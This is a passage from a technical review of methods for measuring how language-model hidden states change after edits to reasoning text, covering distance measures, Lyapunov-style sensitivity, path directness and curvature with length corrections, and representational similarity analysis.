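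These averages leave out four of the 100 random replacements, in which the distance reached between 10,000 and 100,000 and would have dominated the mean. A median would have kept all 100 problems and still described the typical case.

Zhou and colleagues gave the normal and altered runs identical text and found that the attention weights differed by about 0.000035 on average. They call this negligible, four to five orders of magnitude below the change in the hidden states. But attention weights and Euclidean distances have different units, so we can learn little from their ratio about whether the attention change matters. In a text of 300 tokens, the average attention weight is 1/300, or about 0.0033, so a change of 0.000035 is about 1 per cent of the average, which is still small.

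Hidden states grow with depth in other models too, because every layer adds to the running sum. Li, Leng and colleagues (2025) measured this in Qwen2-14B in *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models*. From layer 10 to layer 38 of the model's 40, the states grew by about 8 per cent per layer, or roughly eightfold in all. The states of a few tokens at the start of the input instead grew abruptly at particular layers. An average of Euclidean distances over all tokens could therefore depend mostly on those few.

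Cosine distance does not depend on the lengths of the vectors, but it still needs a scale for comparison. The study of verbal confidence found that natural states at one position in Gemma 3 are nearly parallel. A cosine distance of 0.01 there would look tiny but exceed nearly all the normal variation. For either measure, the best scale is the distance produced by the paraphrase control at the same layer and positions.

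### Changes of direction and changes of length

Two edits can move a state equally far and still have different effects, because one mainly turns the state and the other mainly stretches it. Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, compared the two at equal Euclidean size. To move a state $h$ by a distance $\delta$, they either multiplied it by $\alpha$ or turned it through an angle $\theta$ in a random direction:

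$$\alpha = 1 \pm \frac{\delta}{\lVert h \rVert} \qquad\qquad \theta = \arccos\left(1 - \frac{\delta^2}{2\lVert h \rVert^2}\right)$$

For a state of length 20, a displacement of 5 either changes the length by 25 per cent or turns the state by about 14 degrees. They made these changes at every token in layers 8 to 15 of Pythia-410M, a 24-layer model, and measured the model's loss on ordinary sentences. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the actual next token, so higher is worse. The unedited model's loss was 4.107.

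| Displacement | Rise in loss, length changed | Rise in loss, direction changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.368 |
| 5 | 0.700 | 3.757 |
| 20 | 5.433 | 7.750 |

At the smallest displacement, rotating the hidden states did 42.9 times as much damage as changing their length. The gap narrowed at large displacements, probably because the model's predictions were already close to useless.

A grammar test gave the opposite result. The undisturbed model preferred sentences such as "The dogs run" to "The dogs runs" in 89.5 per cent of 200 pairs. With a displacement of 5, accuracy fell to 69.1 per cent when the length changed, but only to 87.9 per cent when the direction changed. So even within a single model, which kind of change is more harmful depends on the test.

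Changes of direction also grew more than changes of length. Both began with a displacement of 5 at layer 8, and by the last layer the distance to the normal run was 123.8 for changes of direction and 38.9 for changes of length. Vardhan and Teja describe these as amplification by factors of 24.8 and 7.8. But part of the growth comes from the design, because they disturbed the states again at each of the eight layers. Eight perpendicular displacements of 5 would add up to about 14 even if every layer passed them on unchanged.

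The standard control for steering is a random vector of the same length as the steering vector, but the two can change the state in different ways. A random vector is almost perpendicular to the state, so adding one of length 5 to a state of length 20 turns the state by about 14 degrees and lengthens it by only 3 per cent. If the steering vector lies along the state, it mostly lengthens the state, while the random vector mostly turns it. A study can check for this difference by reporting the change in length and the cosine separately for both vectors.

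The factor of 42.9 does not hold across models. OPT-1.3B gave a similar result, with a factor of 32.7 at a displacement of 2, but TinyLlama-1.1B gave the reverse, with small changes of length doing about five times as much damage as changes of direction. Vardhan and Teja suspect the normalisation step, which rescales a state before each block processes it. Pythia and OPT use a version called LayerNorm, while TinyLlama and the Qwen models use RMSNorm. But both versions cancel a change in overall length, so the difference between them does not obviously explain the reversal. Length still matters in both, because each block adds its output to the unscaled state, and the same output has less influence on a longer state. TinyLlama is also the only RMSNorm model in the comparison, so the cause could be some other difference between it and the other models.

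### How fast a small change grows across layers

Distance records how far an edit has moved the states by a given point. The Lyapunov exponent, a measure from the study of chaotic systems, describes how fast a very small change grows. If $\delta_0$ is the initial difference between two runs and $\delta_t$ the difference after $t$ steps, the largest exponent is

$$\lambda = \lim_{t \to \infty}\; \lim_{\lVert \delta_0 \rVert \to 0}\; \frac{1}{t} \ln \frac{\lVert \delta_t \rVert}{\lVert \delta_0 \rVert}$$

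With an exponent of $\lambda = 0.1$, the difference grows by about 10.5 per cent per step and doubles in about seven steps. With a negative exponent, the difference shrinks. A bounded system with a positive exponent is usually called chaotic, because nearby starting points soon lead to quite different states.

Language models fit this definition poorly. As Farid (2026) explains in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, a forward pass has only between 6 and about 100 layers, so $t$ cannot go to infinity and researchers must use a finite-time exponent, the same ratio over a fixed number of steps. Generation has a different problem because the state of the system is the whole text so far, which gets longer with every token and never returns to an earlier state.

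Jaca and colleagues slightly disturbed a token's embedding in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model with 28 layers and 1,536 numbers per hidden state, and measured how the resulting difference in hidden states changed from layer to layer. The difference grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed roughly level through the middle of the network and shrank in the last layers. They found much the same pattern in Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters.

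They then varied the size of the disturbance. In the middle layers, the difference was proportional to the disturbance raised to the power 0.993 ± 0.007, so doubling the disturbance almost exactly doubled the difference. This near-linear response is useful because, within its range, the ratio of the difference to the disturbance barely depends on the size the experimenter chose.

The range has a lower end because the model ran in 16-bit arithmetic, which can represent numbers between 0.5 and 1 only in steps of about 0.00049. Once the disturbance was small enough, the difference between the runs stopped shrinking and stayed at a floor set by this rounding. The disturbances in the main experiments had a total length of 0.00035 or 0.0004. Even if concentrated on one token, they come to about 0.00001 per number, which is close to the smallest disturbance that can be distinguished from rounding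 error on this hardware.

Jaca and colleagues also calculated the largest factor by which each component can stretch a small change. This factor was above 1 for both the attention and feed-forward blocks in every layer. Multiplying these factors does not reliably give the growth through the whole network, because the direction that one layer stretches most may not be the direction that the next layer stretches most. Farid found that training Pythia models makes each layer stretch changes more but makes the stretched directions of successive layers less aligned.

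Jaca and colleagues found that their disturbance shrank in the late layers, while Zhou and colleagues found no shrinkage in the last nine. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Jaca and colleagues changed a state by an amount near the rounding limit, while Zhou and colleagues replaced an entire state. A network can damp very small changes and still pass on large ones, so we can't predict either result from the other.

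Li and colleagues had already proposed a layer-wise exponent in 2025, which they call a quasi-Lyapunov exponent. If $\delta_m$ is a change to the state after layer $m$ and $\delta_{m,n}$ the resulting difference after layer $n$, it is

$$\lambda_{m,n} = \lim_{\lVert \delta_m \rVert \to 0} \frac{1}{n-m} \ln \frac{\lVert \delta_{m,n} \rVert}{\lVert \delta_m \rVert}$$

In Qwen2-14B they found that shallow layers mostly shrank a change and deep layers mostly amplified it, roughly the opposite of what Jaca and colleagues later reported. Much of the difference may come from their procedure. They changed a single number in the state of one token in the sentence "Cats are animals", then looked at the next layer's output. They counted each number in that output as diverging if it changed by more than the original edit, and as converging if it changed by less. By this test a layer can look stable while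 the total distance grows. If all 5,120 numbers in a state change by a tenth of the size of the original edit, every one counts as converging, but the whole vector has moved about seven times as far as the original edit moved it.

The definition is also sensitive to scale. Li and colleagues adjusted the size of the initial change to the activations, but they still computed the exponent from absolute distances. In a model whose hidden states grow in length by 8 per cent per layer, a disturbance that grows at the same rate gets an exponent of about 0.075, which would count as a sign of chaos. Measuring distances relative to the length of the states at each layer would give an exponent of zero.

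### The quiet phase and the jump

In their main experiment, Jaca and colleagues added noise to the embeddings of a whole prompt and let the model write an answer. The model always chose the most probable token, so any difference between the runs with and without noise came from the noise. They measured the cosine distance between the two runs at the last layer as the text grew.

In about 90 per cent of pairs, the distance between the two runs followed the same pattern. At first, both runs wrote the same text and differed only in their hidden states. The distance between those states could shrink, which gives a negative finite-time exponent. When the runs then chose different tokens, the distance jumped and soon levelled off.

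The jump comes from how the model picks tokens. A small shift in the logits doesn't change the choice when the most probable token has a clear lead, so both runs receive the same next token. But if the two leading tokens are nearly tied, the same shift can reverse their order. The runs then receive different embeddings, and every later prediction is based on different text.

There is a quiet phase partly because of the experiment's design. Jaca and colleagues chose noise too weak to change the first token, since stronger noise would have amounted to comparing two unrelated prompts. The main finding is the length of the quiet phase, which varied widely from pair to pair.

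This pattern makes a fitted exponent hard to interpret. Suppose two runs stay 0.001 apart for 50 tokens and are 0.5 apart at token 51. An exponent calculated from the first and last points is $\ln(500)/51$, or about 0.12 per token. If the same jump comes at token 101, the exponent is about 0.06. The exponent mostly reflects how long the runs stayed close together, but it can be misread as a sign that they were diverging the whole time. Jaca and colleagues fitted exponential curves to their data, and the fits were generally poor for this reason.

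They therefore prefer the first-divergence time, the number of tokens generated before the two runs first differ. They measure it for many small disturbances of the same prompt and examine the distribution. A shorter time means greater sensitivity. First-divergence time also avoids a problem with the formal definition, which lets the initial difference shrink to zero before time increases. Unless two tokens are exactly tied, a small enough disturbance changes no tokens in a text of fixed length, so the limit would describe only the quiet phase before the jump.

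First-divergence time has limits too. It treats a trivial change in wording, such as "eggs" to "the eggs", the same as a change in a number, such as 30 to 32. Some pairs of runs never diverge before the text ends, and leaving them out would make the model look more sensitive than it is. After a text edit, the texts differ from the start, so the count has to begin at the first token the model generates itself.

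Li and colleagues also proposed an exponent for generation, which compares the embeddings of the two texts after $m$ tokens, but they reported no values for it. They noted that choosing discrete tokens makes very small differences hard to analyse, and they left chain-of-thought reasoning to future work. As evidence of sensitivity, they set the weakest 5 per cent of activations to zero in every layer. This cut accuracy on 11,528 multiple-choice questions by more than 20 per cent. The result shows that the weak activations matter, but the experiment disturbed every layer rather than making a small change to the starting point.

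### A loop without discrete tokens

*Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (Jones, 2026) studies an unusual form of generation in which small differences can pass from one step to the next. The model receives a fixed prompt followed by a single input vector. After each pass, the next input vector is the average of all token embeddings, weighted by the probabilities the model assigned them. Because the loop never selects a single token, it is smooth, and its finite-time Lyapunov exponents can be calculated.

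For a model that uses the same embeddings for input and output, the effect of a small change after one turn of the loop is

$$DF = \frac{1}{T}\,\Sigma_p\, J$$

Here $J$ describes how the network passes on small changes, $T$ is the temperature, which flattens or sharpens the probabilities, and $\Sigma_p$ measures how widely the embeddings of the likely next tokens are spread. When one token has nearly all the probability, $\Sigma_p$ is close to zero and the change dies out, but the change can grow when several tokens are likely. Ordinary generation also responds to small changes only when several tokens are likely, but each change either switches the chosen token or leaves it the same.

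Jones's loops either settled into repeating text or became chaotic, depending on the temperature and a steering vector. He then reran the loops, changing only how the computer grouped them into batches, which alters the rounding of the last digits. In the smallest model, this changed the text of 173 of 192 chaotic loops but only 7 of 192 repeating ones.

Jones cautions that ordinary generation with a growing text is a different system, so his exponents do not apply to it. The warning about rounding still applies, since Jaca and colleagues cite earlier work in which batch effects alone made ordinary outputs diverge. Before attributing an early divergence to an edit, a researcher should rerun the original under different batch settings and check when those runs diverge. Models that reason in hidden vectors also pass continuous states from step to step, so their stability is a separate question.

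### What the jump says about the written words

The hidden states barely differ until the two runs produce different words, and then the distance jumps. This shows that choosing a token can turn a tiny difference into a large and lasting one. It doesn't by itself establish that the written words drive the computation, because part of the jump would occur even if the two words meant the same thing.

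The experiment also does not show that the jump affected a conclusion. The example prompts Jaca and colleagues give were open questions with no single correct answer, such as a request for a review of propulsion systems for interstellar travel. Two runs on the egg problem could diverge at "eggs to sell" in one and "eggs left" in the other, stay far apart in hidden-state distance, and still both reach 72 dollars.

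Jaca and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that models do not encode the distant future of a text but determine it as they generate. The near ties are equally consistent with this view and with a model whose answer was fixed early, leaving only the wording open. Distance cannot distinguish these explanations because it does not show what the states contain.

Jaca and colleagues also limited how far back each token could attend. When tokens could attend only to themselves, the runs never diverged. With very short windows, they diverged almost at once. With medium windows, the model often wrote enough identical tokens to push the disturbed prompt out of reach, and after that the runs could not diverge. With long windows, the runs diverged again, but later. They conclude that attention carries the disturbance forward, which the architecture already guarantees. The medium-window result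 is more informative about the role of the words, because it shows that identical text was enough to keep the runs together once the disturbed prompt was out of reach.

A fixed-text run would separate the effect of the words from the lingering disturbance caused by the edit. The experimenter lets the two runs diverge, then gives both the same continuation. If the distance between their hidden states stays small on the shared text and grows only when each run is given its own text, the difference comes from the words. Replacing the first differing word with a synonym in one case and a wrong number in another would then show whether meaning matters. If the later states, compared at tokens that both texts share, move equally far in both cases, the jump mostly reflects a change of vocabulary.

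## Measuring the shape of the path and correcting for its length

Shape measures summarize each run as a single number, such as how straight its path is, so researchers can compare differently worded runs of 80 and 300 tokens without pairing up their states. Most of these numbers change with the length of the run, however, so the comparison can still be misleading if an edit makes the model write more or less.

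### Directness, curvature and forward progress

Directness is the straight-line distance from the first hidden state to the last, divided by the length of the path between them. For a path of $T$ steps from $h_0$ to $h_T$,

$$D = \frac{\lVert h_T - h_0 \rVert}{\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t - h_{t-1} \rVert}$$

A straight path has a directness of 1, and a path that ends where it began has a directness of 0. In the earlier two-dimensional example for distances, the original run goes straight from (1, 0) to (3, 0), so its directness is 1. The edited run goes from (1, 1) to (3, 1), back to (2, 1), and then to (3, 1) again. It travels 4 units and ends 2 units from its start, so its directness is 0.5.

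Ye and colleagues use this ratio and call it the Trajectory Alignment Score (TAS). They credit it to a 2025 paper by Kiho Park and colleagues, *The geometry of categorical and hierarchical concepts in large language models*. That credit is doubtful, because the paper is about how models represent categories and hierarchies of concepts, not how states move through a text. The ratio is also older than language models. Biologists call it the straightness index, and *Cancer-driven dynamics of immune cells in a microfluidic environment* (2014) gives the same formula for the paths of moving cells.

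Curvature describes how sharply the path bends at each point. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Reasoning*, and Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, both use Menger curvature. It takes three consecutive states $A$, $B$ and $C$, draws the circle that passes through them, and reports one over the circle's radius $R$:

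$$\kappa(A,B,C) = \frac{1}{R} = \frac{4 \cdot \text{area of triangle } ABC}{|AB|\,|BC|\,|CA|}$$

If both steps have length $s$ and the path turns through an angle $\varphi$, the Menger curvature is $2\sin(\varphi/2)/s$. A right-angled turn therefore has a curvature of 1.41 when the steps are 1 unit long and 0.14 when they are 10 units long. If Menger curvature rises after an edit, the path may be turning more sharply, or the steps may only have become shorter.

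He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Harmful Continuation in Answer-Correct Long-CoT Training Traces*, use a version that ignores step length. Writing $\Delta_t = h_t - h_{t-1}$ for a step, it is one minus the cosine between successive steps:

$$1 - \frac{\Delta_{t-1} \cdot \Delta_t}{\lVert \Delta_{t-1} \rVert\,\lVert \Delta_t \rVert}$$

This gives 0 for a step straight ahead, 1 for a right-angled turn and 2 for a complete reversal. The two definitions can give very different values. When the edited run in the example turns back from (3, 1) to (2, 1), the cosine version gives its maximum of 2, but Menger curvature gives 0 because the three points lie on a straight line.

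Forward progress, also from He and colleagues, measures how much of a step points towards the place where the path ends:

$$G_t = \frac{\Delta_t \cdot (h_T - h_{t-1})}{\lVert h_T - h_{t-1} \rVert}$$

Dividing $G_t$ by the length of the step gives the progress efficiency, which is the cosine between the step and the direction from its starting point to the final state. The final state is wherever the trace stopped, so a step towards it isn't necessarily a step towards the right answer. The last step always has an efficiency of 1 because it ends at the final state.

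### Why a longer trace looks less direct

Suppose that all steps have the same length. Multiplying out the squared distance from start to finish then gives

$$D^2 = \frac{1}{T} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{T}\right)\bar c$$

where $\bar c$ is the average cosine between two different steps. The number of steps appears in the formula even though nothing has been assumed about reasoning.

In a random walk, each step goes in a new random direction. In a space with this many dimensions, the steps are almost perpendicular to each other, so $\bar c$ is close to zero and the directness is about $1/\sqrt{T}$.

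Hidden states might also scatter around a fixed centre instead of wandering. Suppose each state is an independent random point at distance $r$ from that centre, as it might be if the state depended mostly on the current token. Any two such points are about $r\sqrt{2}$ apart, so the distance from the first state to the last is the same as the length of one step, and the directness is $1/T$. The formula gives the same result, because each step partly undoes the one before it and successive steps have a cosine of about −1/2.

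If a path has a slight overall drift, with $\bar c$ at 0.04, its directness falls at first but then settles near $\sqrt{0.04}$, or 0.20.

| Steps | Random walk | Independent points | Walk with slight drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.21 |

An edit can produce this effect without changing how the model reasons. Suppose the model generates 44 extra tokens to correct the false "15 × 2 = 32" in the egg problem, so that a run of 100 steps becomes one of 144. If the states follow a random walk, directness falls from 0.10 to 0.083. A researcher could mistake this drop, which comes only from the extra length, for evidence that the error made the path less direct.

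The spacing of the recorded states matters for the same reason. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo kept the state at every tenth token. Sampling at that interval raises the directness of a 1,000-token random walk from 0.03 to 0.10. Directness values from two studies are comparable only if both sampled the path in the same way.

Researchers who study animal movement have long faced this problem. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo cite Simon Benhamou's 2004 paper *How to reliably estimate the tortuosity of an animal's path*, which compares straightness with other measures of how winding a path is. In cell biology, *Dynamics of single human embryonic stem cells and their pairs* (2016) derives the same $1/\sqrt{T}$ decline for a cell that moves at random, and warns that a single cell may differ considerably from the average. The observed cells stopped following the random-walk curve after about seven hours.

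That departure is more informative than any one value of directness, because it shows where the simple model fails. *Mean squared displacement and sinuosity of three-dimensional random search movements* (2018) recommends using correlated random walks, in which each step tends to continue roughly in the direction of the last, as a similar baseline. Few real animals move that way, but comparing their paths with the model helps identify more complicated behaviour. For a reasoning trace, the corresponding baseline is the directness that a path of the same length would have if the edit had no effect.

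### Harder problems and longer traces

Gjølbye and colleagues tested how much this matters in language models. They asked whether models trained to reason at length follow a different path on hard problems or only a longer one. They used 500 competitive programming problems, which they label Codeforces after the contest site, 500 math problems from MATH, and 500 logic puzzles from SATBench, which require deciding whether a set of conditions can all be true at once.

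To put difficulty on one scale within each subject, they had 32 models attempt every problem and fitted a Rasch model, a standard tool of educational testing. It sets the probability that model $j$ solves problem $i$ at

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_j - b_i)}}$$

where $\theta_j$ is the model's ability and $b_i$ the problem's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. The resulting difficulties agreed moderately with outside labels such as contest ratings, with rank correlations between 0.42 and 0.56.

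The main comparison paired six reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned models from the same families, such as DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Two of the reasoning models shared a baseline, so there were eleven models. Each wrote five solutions per problem, and the researchers recorded hidden states at five layers. They measured only the reasoning before the final answer. The reasoning models mark this part with tags, but for the baselines the researchers inferred where it ended, for instance from the start of the program code.

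For each model and layer, they then fitted a line that predicts directness from length alone:

$$\bar D_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log N_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $\bar D_i$ is the average directness on problem $i$, and $N_i$ is the average number of tokens. The residual $\varepsilon_i$ is the part of the directness that length does not predict. A positive residual means the path was straighter than the line predicts for a trace of that length. They then calculated the rank correlation between these residuals and difficulty.

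Before the correction, harder Codeforces problems had much less direct paths. The median correlation among the reasoning models was −0.73. After the correction it was +0.41, so the same data now showed straighter paths on harder problems. The other subjects gave weaker results:

| Correlation of corrected directness with difficulty (median) | Reasoning models | Baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Codeforces | +0.41 | −0.04 |
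| MATH | +0.05 | −0.11 |
| SATBench | +0.26 | +0.24 |

The two groups of models differ clearly only on the programming problems. On the logic puzzles, the baselines show nearly the same pattern as the reasoning models, so training for reasoning can't be the cause there. On the mathematics problems, little of the pattern remains.

The programming result held up in several checks. The correlation was positive for all six reasoning models, and the median was positive at every one of the five layers. The correlation was already present in the first tenth of the trace and hardly changed afterwards. But it was much weaker among failed solutions (+0.10) than among correct ones (+0.40).

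Gjølbye and colleagues also measured how much Menger curvature varies along each path. On Codeforces, the reasoning models' paths bent more evenly on harder problems, with a median correlation of −0.52 after correction, while the baselines' correlations were near zero. Low variation in curvature doesn't mean a path is straight, since a circle's curvature is constant.

To see what the models were writing on these problems, Gjølbye and colleagues had three smaller language models label every sentence. In the four models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the link between difficulty and corrected directness coincided with more changes of strategy and more expressions of doubt. It is odd that paths look straighter when the text changes strategy more often. Directness may be a poor measure of whether an argument goes straight to its goal. The researchers call these links descriptive because the labels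 and the paths come from the same text.

### The choice of correction

A regression removes the effect of length only if it uses the right curve. Take three paths made entirely of independent points, so that directness is exactly $1/T$, and fit a line to the logarithm of their length:

| Steps | Actual directness | Predicted by the line | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0100 | 0.0091 | +0.0009 |
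| 400 | 0.0025 | 0.0044 | −0.0019 |
| 1,600 | 0.0006 | −0.0003 | +0.0009 |

The longest path seems straighter than expected, although all three are pure scatter. The line predicts a negative directness for it, which is impossible. If the easier problems in a collection produce medium-length traces and the hardest produce the longest, this misfit alone could create a positive correlation between difficulty and corrected directness.

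Gjølbye and colleagues tried three other corrections. The first used $1/\sqrt{N}$ in place of $\log N$. The second took the logarithm of both directness and length, which fits both the random walk and the scatter exactly. The third compared only traces in the same length band. They then calculated how well each correction's results agreed in rank with those of the original.

| Alternative correction | Agreement for directness | Agreement for variation in curvature |
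|---|---|---|
| $1/\sqrt{N}$ | +0.96 | +0.96 |
| Logarithms of both | −0.003 | +0.95 |
| Bands of similar length | −0.62 | +0.50 |

The two corrections may agree closely in the first row because they share a bias. A line in $1/\sqrt{N}$ makes the same kind of mistake on the three scattered paths above as a line in $\log N$, again leaving the longest path above the line. The logarithmic correction doesn't have this bias, and the agreement for directness disappears when it is used.

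Gjølbye and colleagues report that the gap between reasoning models and baselines on Codeforces remains under all four corrections, though its size varies. They also found little correlation between the residuals and length, but a rank correlation can miss a dip at middle lengths, as in the small example, where the residuals have no rank correlation with length. Variation in curvature is steadier across the corrections, but its median among the reasoning models on Codeforces shrinks from about −0.50 with the original correction to −0.02 when the traces have similar lengths.

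The strong negative correlation in the raw data is mostly an effect of length, so any study that compares paths of different lengths has to account for length. The positive correlation that appears after correcting for length is less certain, because its strength depends on which curve is chosen, and the data are not enough to decide between the curves.

Comparing traces of similar length is the most transparent method, since it assumes no curve relating the measure to length. Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, used it to check a different measure, the average size of the steps between adjacent tokens, with more weight on the layers that changed the state most. In reasoning models, correct solutions to mathematics problems tended to have larger steps. Correct solutions also tend to be shorter, so the measure might only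 have reflected length. For Qwen3-4B on 500 MATH problems, it still helped distinguish correct from incorrect solutions within groups of similar length, but token count alone remained a competitive predictor of correctness.

Experiments with edits can often avoid regression. In a fixed-text run where the edit keeps the number of tokens the same, both paths have the same length and need no correction. When the model writes its own continuation, the researcher can stop both runs after the same number of new tokens. That discards the end of the longer run, so it also helps to compare the complete edited run with unedited runs of similar length on the same problem.

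### A failed attempt to control the path

A correlation between difficulty and directness does not establish what makes the path more or less direct. One possible cause is the model's information about how hard the problem is. Gjølbye and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict difficulty from the hidden states of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The probe gives a direction in hidden-state space along which predicted difficulty increases.

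First they removed this direction from the recorded states and recalculated the corrected correlation, which changed by less than 0.03 per cent. They then kept removing directions until a probe could barely predict difficulty. On Codeforces this took three rounds, and the correlation fell from 0.4829 to 0.4828.

These two tests were unlikely to find much. Each hidden state in this model has 3,584 numbers, and directness depends on movement in all of them, so removing three directions can hardly matter unless those three carry a large share of the movement. The tests also altered the recorded states only after the model had run, so the model had the removed information throughout its run.

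In the more demanding test, an activation intervention, the researchers added the difficulty direction to the model's hidden states while it reasoned. They used nine strengths, from three standard deviations below normal to three above, and compared the results with those for a random direction and one perpendicular to the difficulty direction. The correlation did not change steadily as the steering grew stronger, which it should have done if the information about difficulty shaped the path. It ranged from 0.36 to 0.53 for the difficulty direction, from 0.26 to 0.43 for the random one and from 0.32 to 0.49 for the perpendicular one.

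At strength zero, nothing was added to the states in any of the three conditions, so the results of 0.53, 0.37 and 0.32 should have differed only by chance. An effect would have had to be larger than that spread to be visible. Gjølbye and colleagues conclude that the readable difficulty direction does not drive the shape of the path. The experiment gives no sign that it does, but a modest effect could have gone unnoticed.

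### Different paths with the same shape

Two runs can have identical directness and end in different places. Suppose two runs each take 100 steps of 1 unit. They share the first 90 steps, which return to the starting point. One run then goes 10 units in a straight line, and the other goes 10 units in the opposite direction. Both have travelled 100 units and ended 10 units from the start, so both have a directness of 0.10, but their final states are 20 units apart.

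Curvature might not distinguish the two runs either. If their last shared step is at right angles to both final stretches, they have the same curvature at every point, even if one ends in 72 dollars and the other in 78.

Directness stays the same when the whole path is shifted, rotated or enlarged, or when its steps are reordered, because the sum of the steps and their total length do not depend on order. An unchanged directness after an edit is therefore no evidence that the edit left the computation unchanged. Measuring the distance between the original and edited runs at the same positions would show the difference as soon as they diverge.

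Directness also depends too heavily on the first and last states, which alone determine the numerator. A single hidden state mostly reflects its own token, so two traces may differ in directness because one ends in a full stop and the other in a numeral. Starting and ending both measurements at the same kind of token reduces this problem, as does averaging the states over a short stretch at each end.

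### Keeping the logic and changing the words

The insensitivity to shifts and rotations can also be useful. If two arguments have the same logical form but different subjects, their hidden states may lie in different regions but trace similar shapes. To test this, Zhou, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 write 30 logical arguments of 8 to 16 steps each, then adapt them to 20 topics, such as weather and sport, and write them in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. This gave 2,430 sequences.

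The researchers ran the texts through several small Qwen models and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. For each step of an argument, they averaged the final-layer hidden states over all the step's tokens, so the path has one point per step instead of one per token. They compared sequences by the positions of these points, by the movements from one point to the next (which they call velocities), and by Menger curvature. The scores below are average similarities for Qwen3 0.6B among sequences that share a logical form, a topic or a language, where 1 is a perfect match.

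| | Same logic | Same topic | Same language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Velocity | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Curvature | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.13 |

Language has the most influence on the positions of the hidden states, but logical form matters most for their curvature. The other models gave similar figures, with a curvature score for shared logic of 0.58 in the Llama model. Zhou, Wang and colleagues conclude that logic controls how the states move, and that models have learned logical structure beyond the surface of the text.

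The experiment does not rule out the simpler explanation that versions of the same argument have similar curvature because their sentence lengths follow a similar pattern. For example, the third step of the argument may be a long conditional sentence in every topic and language, and the fourth a short conclusion. Sentence length affects an average over tokens, and so the size of the steps along the path, and Menger curvature depends directly on step size.

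As a control, the researchers shuffled the steps of each argument. The similarity of positions hardly changed, while the curvature score for shared logic fell from 0.53 to 0.02, so the curvature measure depends on step order. But shuffling also destroys any shared rhythm. And if each version received its own random order, the third step of one no longer corresponded to the third step of another, so the curvature score would have fallen whether or not the models follow logic.

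A sharper test would change the logic of a text but keep its rhythm. Ye and colleagues, for example, changed "Every wumpus" to "No wumpus", which alters what follows from the rule with little change to the sentence. If curvature depends on logic, this edit should change it more than a translation or a paraphrase does. Zhou, Wang and colleagues studied only models reading a given text, and they say they can't relate their measures to the accuracy of answers.

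### Sentences written after the answer

Models often keep writing after they have found the answer, checking it again or trying another method. He et al. examined whether the hidden states still make progress in these passages. They took 4,780 traces with correct answers to mathematics problems and had a 27-billion-parameter model mark the unnecessary sentences at the end. A separate model read the traces, and the researchers recorded its hidden state at the end of each sentence. The paths therefore show the hidden states of the model that read the traces, not the model that wrote them.

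| Average per sentence | Kept | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | 44.92 | 21.91 |
| Forward progress | 20.50 | 10.79 |
| Progress efficiency | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Displacement per token | 2.83 | 1.65 |
| Forward progress per token | 1.28 | 0.84 |
| Curvature (cosine version) | 1.17 | 1.09 |

On every measure except curvature, the removed part scored lower in 79 per cent of traces. He et al. interpret this as movement that has lost its direction while the text remains hard to predict.

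However, dividing average forward progress by average displacement gives 0.46 for the kept sentences and 0.49 for the removed ones. Per unit of displacement, the states moved towards the end of the trace about as much in both parts. The removed sentences probably have lower average efficiency because more of them hardly moved the state, and such sentences score close to zero. He and colleagues note that many sentences in both groups had almost no displacement. So the states moved less after the answer, but there is little sign that they moved in a worse direction.

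An efficiency near 0.5 also isn't strong evidence of purposeful movement. Independent random points around a fixed centre have an efficiency of 0.5 at every step but the last, because each step starts at one random point and the path ends at another. Efficiency therefore needs this kind of baseline as much as directness does.

The removed sentences always come last in the trace, so the comparison also fails to separate unnecessary sentences from late ones. A better control would be late sentences from other traces, at the same relative position, that the editor would have kept.

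He and colleagues also tested whether the removed passages matter for training. A small Llama model trained on the shortened traces averaged 45.7 per cent on three mathematics tests, compared with 36.3 per cent after training on the full ones. A Qwen model that was already strong in mathematics gained about two points. They then built a tool that needed less computation to find the cutting point. The Llama model scored 49.3 per cent after training on traces cut by this tool, but only 29.0 per cent when the traces were cut at random places with the same average amount removed, so shortening alone does not explain the benefit.

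That result supports the choice of what to cut, but it provides little evidence about the geometric measures, because the large editor chose cuts from the text without using hidden states. The tool that needs less compute does use a measure of hidden-state progress, along with measures of uncertainty and the editor's decisions as training examples. He and colleagues leave measuring each component's contribution to future work.

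## Comparing what the states encode before and after the edit

The hidden states of an edited run may be far from the original ones and still encode the same information, or stay close and lack the one number required for the next step. Measures of distance and shape cannot distinguish these cases. One way to examine what the states encode is to compare many problems and see which ones the model represents as similar.

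### From states to a table of dissimilarities

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from brain research. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe it for patterns of brain activity, but the procedure also works for hidden states:

1. Choose a layer and a position that plays the same role in every problem, such as the end of the second step. Record the original run's state there for each of $N$ problems.
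2. Calculate the dissimilarity between every two of these states, for instance their Euclidean distance. The results fill an $N \times N$ matrix with zeros on the diagonal.
3. Do the same for the edited runs.
4. Correlate the $N(N-1)/2$ entries above the diagonal of one matrix with the matching entries of the other.

If $h_i$ is the state for problem $i$ in the original run and $h'_i$ the state in the edited run, the score is

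$$\text{RSA} = \operatorname{corr}_{i<j}\big(d(h_i, h_j),\; d(h'_i, h'_j)\big)$$

Nili and colleagues recommend a rank correlation, because there is usually no reason to assume a linear relationship between the two sets of dissimilarities.

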